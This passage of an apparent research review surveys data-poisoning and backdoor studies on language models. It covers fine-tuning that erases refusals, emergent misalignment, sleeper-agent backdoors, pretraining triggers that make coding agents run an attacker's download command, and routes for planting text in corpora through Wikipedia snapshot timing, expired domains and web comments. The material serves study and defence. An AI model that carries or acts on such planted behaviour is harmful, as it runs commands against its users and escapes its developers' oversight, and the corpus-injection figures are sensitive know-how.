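Training on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on them took only five gradient steps, one per pass, because all ten fitted into one batch. Another set of ten examples, with nothing explicitly harmful in them, raised GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3% after ten passes.

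So few examples were probably enough because the models had already learned how to answer such requests in pretraining, and safety training had only taught them to refuse. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes relatively shallow changes to a model. Even harmless data weakened its effect. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5% under the same system prompt.

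Clean examples helped protect the model here, provided they showed the right behaviour. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests followed by refusals into the 100 harmful examples. Adding 10 of these safe examples reduced the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 72.1%, adding 50 reduced it to 26.4%, and adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%. Every run used the same number of harmful examples, so that number alone could not predict the outcome.

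A trigger greatly weakened this protection. Qi and colleagues added one to the 100 harmful examples and again included 100 safe examples without it. The resulting model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data suppressed the implanted behaviour less when the trigger was present.

### A thousand examples for a useful assistant

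Small datasets can also teach wanted behaviour. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model into an assistant using 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from web forums and how-to articles, selecting for quality and variety, and wrote most of the others themselves. The examples totalled about 750,000 tokens, less than twice as many as the 250 gibberish documents.

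People compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, so GPT-4, the strongest of the other assistants in 2023, still won most of its comparisons. They tended to prefer the model's answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model was less robust than a commercial product.

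Adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 training examples improved the model's conversation. The original examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when people talked with it. After Zhou and colleagues retrained it with the dialogues included, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. These figures come from only ten conversations with each version.

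In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as many questions and answers from the same group of forums did not improve the model, but using more varied prompts and better answers did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

That would also explain why ten examples could undo a refusal. But *LIMA* shows only how little data can bring out an ability that a model already has when that data isn't mixed with any other. Its 1,000 examples were the entire dataset, and the model went through them several times.

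### Broad changes from narrow datasets

The harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues changed the behaviour they demonstrated, which was how models respond to harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is more surprising, because fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Experiments on it have generally used thousands of examples, though 1,500 examples of risky financial advice were also enough in the study of homeopathic learning.

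In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 such datasets. They required at least 4,000 examples per dataset to reduce the chance that a weak result reflected a shortage of data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data.

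The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, even though both models trained on the same examples. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how far a given model will change. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen may have changed so little because the researchers trained added parameters in only part of its unusual architecture. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the change rather than fine-tuning itself.

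The measured effect also depends on the questions asked. Many studies report the share of misaligned answers to the same eight open-ended questions. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, although the broader test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked the change during training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and three more in one run. The two that did so in both runs were among the largest, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and misalignment.

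The whole run took 43 gradient steps of 128 examples each. In the open models that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant change came between steps 8 and 36 (roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples). By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so broad misalignment took more training than the narrow coding skill. This is only a rough guide to how many examples are necessary, because Schreiber and Goldstein stopped longer runs early and did not train on smaller datasets.

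Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the original setting. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the coding task.

The training examples need not be malicious. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on toilet humour. A filter that checks only for harmful content would miss such data. However, rates this low depend heavily on how a judge scores borderline answers.

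For broad changes without a trigger, the share of bad examples seems to matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that whether a model became broadly misaligned depended on the fraction that were incorrect. Safe examples likewise gave protection in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, the fraction hardly mattered.

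The same study found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Some apparent recoveries may therefore reflect a change in answer length, with the model's behaviour changing less than the scores suggest.

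## Whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives later training

A behaviour planted in pretraining matters in practice only if it survives the post-training that developers do before they release a model. Post-training is short compared with pretraining, but it directly shapes how the model answers requests, and a backdoor would change those answers. The gibberish experiment, in which 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour, stopped before post-training.

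### Four planted behaviours after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million) came from poisoned documents. They then gave the models supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training. The table shows what remained of four planted behaviours.

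| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Favouring one product, or a false claim, over another | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

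"Survived" here means only that the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish experiment at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues later found a threshold between those two amounts, as 100 of their documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (420,000 tokens) succeeded. Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training and Souly and colleagues before it, so the match suggests that post-training does little to raise the amount of text needed for this behaviour. However, the two designs differ in many ways, and the match may be partly luck.

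The attack on refusals may have failed because post-training worked directly against it. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poisoned documents from the same public dataset that supplied the safe answers for post-training. Post-training dealt less directly with the other planted behaviours, producing gibberish and repeating the prompt.

Another possible reason is the models' limited ability. With the trigger present, the poisoned models behaved very differently from clean ones and often produced incoherent text, so post-training had not removed every effect of the poison. A model trained on more data might have given a coherent harmful answer instead. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the data used in a full training run for models of this type, and they leave the question open.

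### Later training that targets the behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested later training that does target the planted behaviour. They took the Pythia models that switched from English to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on 2,000 German questions with English answers. They used this as a stand-in for safety training, treating the examples as equivalent to harmless answers to harmful requests. After 250 gradient steps the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the models had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

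This simulated alignment test shows that brief training on the right examples can suppress a backdoor, even if none of them includes its trigger. But Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who does not know about a backdoor would train against the planted behaviour only if safety training already targets it, as it does with answering harmful requests. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

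*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of triggered behaviour, one of which was inserting vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

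Zhang and colleagues object that this experiment only approximates an attack on pretraining, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The experiment shows that safety training can leave a well-established backdoor in place, but it did not test whether a few web documents could establish one.

In a newer experiment on software agents, later training weakened the planted behaviour much more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three coding models until a trigger made them produce a harmful command on every test prompt. They then trained the models on clean examples of successful software work, followed by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks.

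| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, although no example targeted it. Reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But Zhan and colleagues used only 100 test prompts, so the rise could be due to chance.

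Behaviours from fine-tuning may also be easier to erase than those from pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the total amount of training text about music fixed and moved some of it from post-training into pretraining. The resulting models predicted music text less well right after post-training but better after further fine-tuning on chemistry. If backdoors behave like this knowledge, experiments that plant them by fine-tuning underestimate how long backdoors planted in pretraining would last.

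Post-training leaves most traces of ordinary documents in place. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares documents that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saw once with similar documents it never saw. The average difference in the model's scores between the two groups fell to 70% of its earlier value after supervised fine-tuning, but was back at 89% after preference training and reinforcement learning. Accuracy at telling the groups apart fell from 0.77 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Which documents left the strongest traces also changed considerably, so what the model retains of any one document can change a lot even when the average is stable.

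### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues tracked a harmful action planted in pretraining through to the finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, which is about 500,000 documents at the length they used. The planted behaviour was to respond to a trigger with a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

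Each model then went through clean post-training as a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for the computer to run. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples. The main set was half command-line work and half general tasks, with safety examples added. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers on safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

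Hu and colleagues compared two triggers, a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request and a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts with topics and phrasings absent from the poisoned documents. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

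| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, at least once in 32 attempts | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Natural, single attempt | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

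The natural trigger was far more effective, and it worked equally well with file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for familiar ones. The agents had therefore learned a general pattern instead of a list of paths. An attacker also needs no access to the victim's computer, because the user's request can supply the trigger.

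The poison caused the effect, since agents trained without it never produced the command, with or without a trigger. On matching tasks without the rare string, the poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Hu and colleagues searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. However, an AI judge rated 98.5% of a sample from the natural-trigger tests, and 93.7% of one from the rare-string tests, as commands that would have worked.

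Preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect, as in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate for the natural trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have had opposite effects in the two experiments. Zhan and colleagues saw the backdoor weaken, while Hu and colleagues saw success rise from an average of 30.2% for the natural trigger and 0.4% for the rare string. But a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format that the tests use, so its low scores are weak evidence of what else it has learned. Fine-tuning taught the model the format and made the backdoor visible. It may also have weakened the underlying association, but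 Hu and colleagues' experiment cannot show by how much.

### What the 32-attempt measure inflates

How far 32 attempts inflate a single-attempt rate depends on how the successes are spread over the prompts. If $p_x$ is the chance of the command on one attempt at prompt $x$, the expected 32-attempt rate over $m$ prompts is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}(1-p_x)^{32}.$$

With the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of attempts. If every prompt had that same chance, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. On those prompts, the command appeared in about one attempt in six.

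The 32-attempt rate also makes the effect of model size look smaller, because repeated attempts raise low rates many times over but can't raise any rate above 100%. For the natural trigger, the largest model's rate was about 70 times the smallest model's with one attempt, but about 7 times with 32.

The single-attempt rate is the right measure of the risk in a single encounter. Even by that measure, the largest agent produced the command about half the time when a request contained the natural trigger.

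### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All these figures come from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how systems normally behave. Hu and colleagues also trained models on documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations, with the same share of poisoned tokens. In the largest finished agent, the 32-attempt success rate for the natural trigger was 92.7% when the documents stated the rule and 3.2% when they demonstrated it. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

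Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a response pattern from a demonstration, and that clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite this pattern. They suggest that the model learns something more like a fact from a statement, and can draw on it later when choosing an action. Post-training teaches the model how to use its tools but does not correct the false fact.

They did not test this explanation by examining what the models had stored, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways. The statements came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and earlier experiments found that varied wording helped models learn facts. The demonstrations also used different conversation formats from the finished agent's, so the models may have failed to carry the behaviour over to a new format.

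Behaviours planted through demonstrations sometimes survive later training. Zhang and colleagues also used sample conversations in formats different from the final one, yet the gibberish behaviour lasted through post-training even when the poisoned documents made up only 0.001% of the tokens. Gibberish after a trigger looks much the same in any format. Writing an exact command while acting as an agent is a more specific response, and it may depend more on the model having learned a rule it can apply in a new setting.

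### How the effect changed with fewer documents

Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model again with fewer documents stating the rule for the rare string, to find out how few were enough. The table compares these runs with one of the main runs. Each row is a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
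| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the 1.4% is about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the single-attempt rate is about 22 of 32,000 outputs. The higher rate with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 is probably noise. Cutting the documents tenfold, from 500,000 to 50,000, reduced the single-attempt rate about a hundredfold.

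In the five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command. The success rate was already zero after supervised fine-tuning, so the later stages cannot have removed the behaviour. Either the models never learned it or supervised fine-tuning erased it. The 250 documents that were enough for gibberish are therefore not enough for every behaviour.

These runs also do not establish how many documents an attacker would need. That number depends on the success rate the attacker requires, and the largest model was not tested between 50,000 and 500,000 documents, the range over which its success rate rose most. The number could also change with how the documents are written, since stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it.

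### Why model size can help or hurt survival

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. The trend with model size is clear for the natural trigger but weaker for the rare string, because the middle model's range overlaps both of the others and the ranges of the smallest and largest models almost meet.

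The models differed in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. All three trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Earlier experiments on rare text showed that smaller models also forget faster, so the long pretraining run may have erased more of the behaviour from the smallest model before post-training began.

One of the additional runs fits this explanation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached a 32-attempt rate of 20.8% for the rare string. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with about ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged 4.0%, and the best of three runs reached 9.4%. The shorter run's higher score can't be explained by the number of poisoned documents or the poisoning rate, since both were lower. Less forgetting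 could explain it, but the difference could also be due to chance because it was a single run.

Planted preferences showed the opposite trend with size. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples, then measured again how much each favoured the chosen company over its competitor. The table shows the difference in this preference, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned.

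| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, increasing the poisoning rate from 0.001% to 0.1% barely raised the remaining preference, from 2.3 to 2.6 points above the clean model. But Graf and colleagues tested only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so shifts this small are hard to distinguish from zero.

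These findings could be reconciled if larger models learn more from clean post-training as well as from poison. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, clean data removed a general behaviour but not a triggered one. Greater size would then help post-training remove a general preference more than it would help remove a backdoor. No experiment has tested this by planting both in the same models.

Any explanation would also need to account for why the product preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added preference training, but neither group varied those choices within its experiment.

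### Complex behaviours and broad tendencies

The agent experiment planted one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test more flexible behaviours that an attacker might want, such as a command adapted to the computer it runs on, a trigger that depends on a combination of circumstances, or a subtle flaw tailored to the code an agent is editing. They leave open whether pretraining could plant these as durably. The behaviours that did survive could all be learned as a simple response or preference.

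Broad tendencies can last through post-training, but the evidence comes from much larger amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For some models, they added documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

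Before post-training, a model without the added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples and 51% for the one trained on bad examples. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, with a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents.

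By contrast, the model that had seen the bad examples throughout training chose the bad action less often after post-training than the model without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing undesirable behaviour early may make it easier to address in post-training. A planted tendency can therefore survive, fade or reverse, and its strength before post-training is a poor predictor of which will happen.

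These results show that pretraining can have a lasting effect on complicated behaviour, but they don't show that a few hundred or a few thousand documents are enough. The good examples alone came to about 7.5 million documents. The results also concern multiple-choice answers by single models, not actions by an agent, and involve no trigger.

### Late training on high-quality data

The agent experiment also left out midtraining on selected, higher-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether such a stage would change how poison persists. Whether midtraining would erase poison from earlier in the run is a separate question from how strongly poison would act if it entered the midtraining data.

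There are reasons to expect later training to erase some of a planted behaviour. In Hubble, passages from the first quarter of a run left no memory in the finished model, and clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Midtraining often begins with a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, so its updates could overwrite more. The behaviour of one model that Tice and colleagues trained on bad examples even seemed to improve during midtraining, although the midtraining data contained more such examples. But an agent's response to a rare trigger may have little in common with the mathematics, code and long documents that midtraining usually contains. No study has measured how such a backdoor changes during midtraining.

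Tice and colleagues found that examples added late in training had an outsized effect. They trained one model with good examples only in the final 1% of training before post-training. This took about 500 million tokens, less than a tenth of the amount they used when spreading good examples through the whole run. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Bad examples added late also made behaviour worse even after post-training, unlike bad examples spread through the whole run.

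However, the end of training is not always the most influential point. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures how well a finished model predicts the text it saw at each stage of training. Models retained text from some points better than from others, and the best point depended on the training settings. Developers often put their best data last, but the learning rate is near zero by then, so each update is small and the model may learn little from the data. The same limit would apply to poisoned documents, as it did to poisoned examples at the end of a fine-tuning run.

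## How planted text can reach a training corpus

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider can't do that, and would have to get the text onto a page that a crawler copies. The text would then have to survive processing that discards most of the crawled text.

### From web pages to a corpus

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them. Many developers start building a training corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of these copies. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Fewer than one in sixty of those documents entered the main training mix, which also includes text from other sources.

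An extraction tool first reduces each page to plain text, dropping menus and other material around the main content. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, come from blocked addresses, repeat themselves or contain common spam phrases. A language classifier keeps pages in the wanted languages, and a quality classifier scores how much each page resembles good writing. These steps are meant to remove junk, and none checks whether a statement is true or why someone wrote it.

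Deduplication removes exact copies and reduces each group of near-copies to one document, so if a planted page were copied word for word across many sites, only one copy would remain. Developers then decide how much of each source to include. Ettinger and colleagues planned their deduplication so that they could repeat the better pages afterwards. A planted page that scored well could appear several times in training.

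### Altering pages that datasets already use

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do this.

Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. To check that people still downloaded the datasets, they bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests, without serving any poisoned images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. This attack is mainly a risk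 for image models, because Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute stored copies of their text.

An attacker could also plant text in the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that training datasets use. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is taken. Snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit shortly beforehand. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing records that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made cautious assumptions about timing, but expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

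Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for the first OLMo models, 4.3% of which came from Wikipedia. That is more than the 0.1% they used in their own experiments. But the calculation treats a share of articles as a share of tokens. It also assumes that the attacker replaces entire articles, whereas adding a sentence to each would poison far less text.

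If the number of documents matters more than their share, the Wikipedia result is worrying even without that calculation. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% of them is about 400,000, or 1,600 times as many documents as the gibberish experiment used.

Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the ten image datasets now include cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. But several image datasets released after the warning still lack them. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

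Carlini and colleagues also warned Wikipedia and suggested snapshotting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so trusted editors can correct it first. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. They do not report that Wikipedia has adopted either change.

Wikipedia is now a tiny part of some corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The earlier 4.3% is not directly comparable because it is a share of the amount of data, not of the number of documents. A larger corpus reduces Wikipedia's share but not the number of articles an attacker could alter.

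### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest of the web, and in July 2026 reported that public comments could provide one. Many websites let visitors add text to pages they don't own. The researchers' method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such text reaches a finished corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{text is extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters}).$$

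The second and third probabilities are conditional on the text having passed the earlier steps. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues checked 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot for signs of a comment section. They then replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The table shows what would happen to attempts to plant text on a million randomly chosen pages.

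| Step | Share that passes | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is about 0.13%. The planted text seems to have made little difference to filtering, because only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed, compared with 5.5% of the altered pages. Deduplication of whole documents removed none of the planted comments, since each was on a different page.

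At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a corpus. Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. The upper end may be more realistic, because in a separate count only 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the attacker can post only on those pages, and comments there survive equally often, the attack would take about 820,000 attempts.

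However, planting comments on 250 pages might not be enough to implant a behaviour. A comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text as the 250 gibberish documents, and each comment would be surrounded by unrelated text from the page. Nobody has tested whether a model can learn a backdoor from so little planted text.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove planted text. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Gibberish with its trigger, which teaches the behaviour that needed just 250 documents, survived in only 1.2%.

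Online advertising was not a workable route, even though it also places outsiders' text on other people's pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser loads any adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts were in separate frames that text extraction could not read, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

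All these figures come from simulations using one open pipeline. Graf and colleagues posted only to test sites on their own computers, so they did not measure how many comments real websites would block. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter the web differently.

### Smaller languages and open pipelines

Graf and colleagues warn that models for languages with less text online may be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text. That share probably matters more for general claims, which compete with other text on the same subject, than for backdoors with invented triggers, which seem to depend little on the amount of clean text.

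Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for English Wikipedia on 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison. The share of articles that malicious edits could reach ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing of each snapshot easier to predict, and some have fewer people checking edits. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

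When a group publishes its data pipeline, an attacker can see which sources it uses and how it processes them, and so has less to guess. Graf and colleagues say it is still unclear how much this would help an attacker in practice. Publishing the data also lets outsiders search it for planted text.

### Campaigns to feed false text to AI systems

In 2026 several groups openly set out to plant text in training corpora. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described one such project, launched that January, which asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The data includes code with deliberate errors. The organisers want to damage AI models in general because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

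There is no evidence yet that the project has affected any model. Its aim also requires much more text than a backdoor does, because models tolerate a fair amount of noise in their training data. Plausible but faulty code might do more harm than noise, but the large amount of working code in the training data would still dilute its effect.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had gained 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated the claim as fact, though it appears to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

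Other campaigns have political or commercial aims. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarises reporting from August on a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days to influence chatbots' answers. The article warns that such material becomes training data, but gives no evidence that these reports did.

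### Repeating a page and learning from it

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval, which means they look up web pages when a user asks a question and add the text to the model's input. A false page can produce a false answer this way without changing the model's parameters, and the error should disappear once the system stops retrieving the page. A model that learned a falsehood in training can repeat it without web access, long after the source page has gone.

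The DuckDuckGo case looks like retrieval rather than training. The summary answered a question about a supposed event in June 2026 using posts that were at most weeks old when AdNews reported that the summary had already been corrected. AdNews's report gives no evidence that anyone had trained a model on those posts.

Retrieval also seems to explain most of what researchers found during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants for a NATO-accredited research centre. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers, though citing a source does not necessarily mean endorsing it. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers mainly attribute the citations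 to how the assistants select sources.

How often a chatbot repeats false claims depends heavily on what else it can find. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked two models about subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites, in about 70% of 128 answers. By contrast, Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

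### When training does change a model

The best evidence that existing propaganda can influence a model through training concerns Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched text that the state had scripted or coordinated. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

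They then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on such documents. After only 6,400 of them, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Retrieval cannot explain this, because the two models differed only in their training. But the documents came after all the original pretraining, when they would be most likely to affect the model, so the experiment does not show that 6,400 documents scattered through a full pretraining run would have the same effect.

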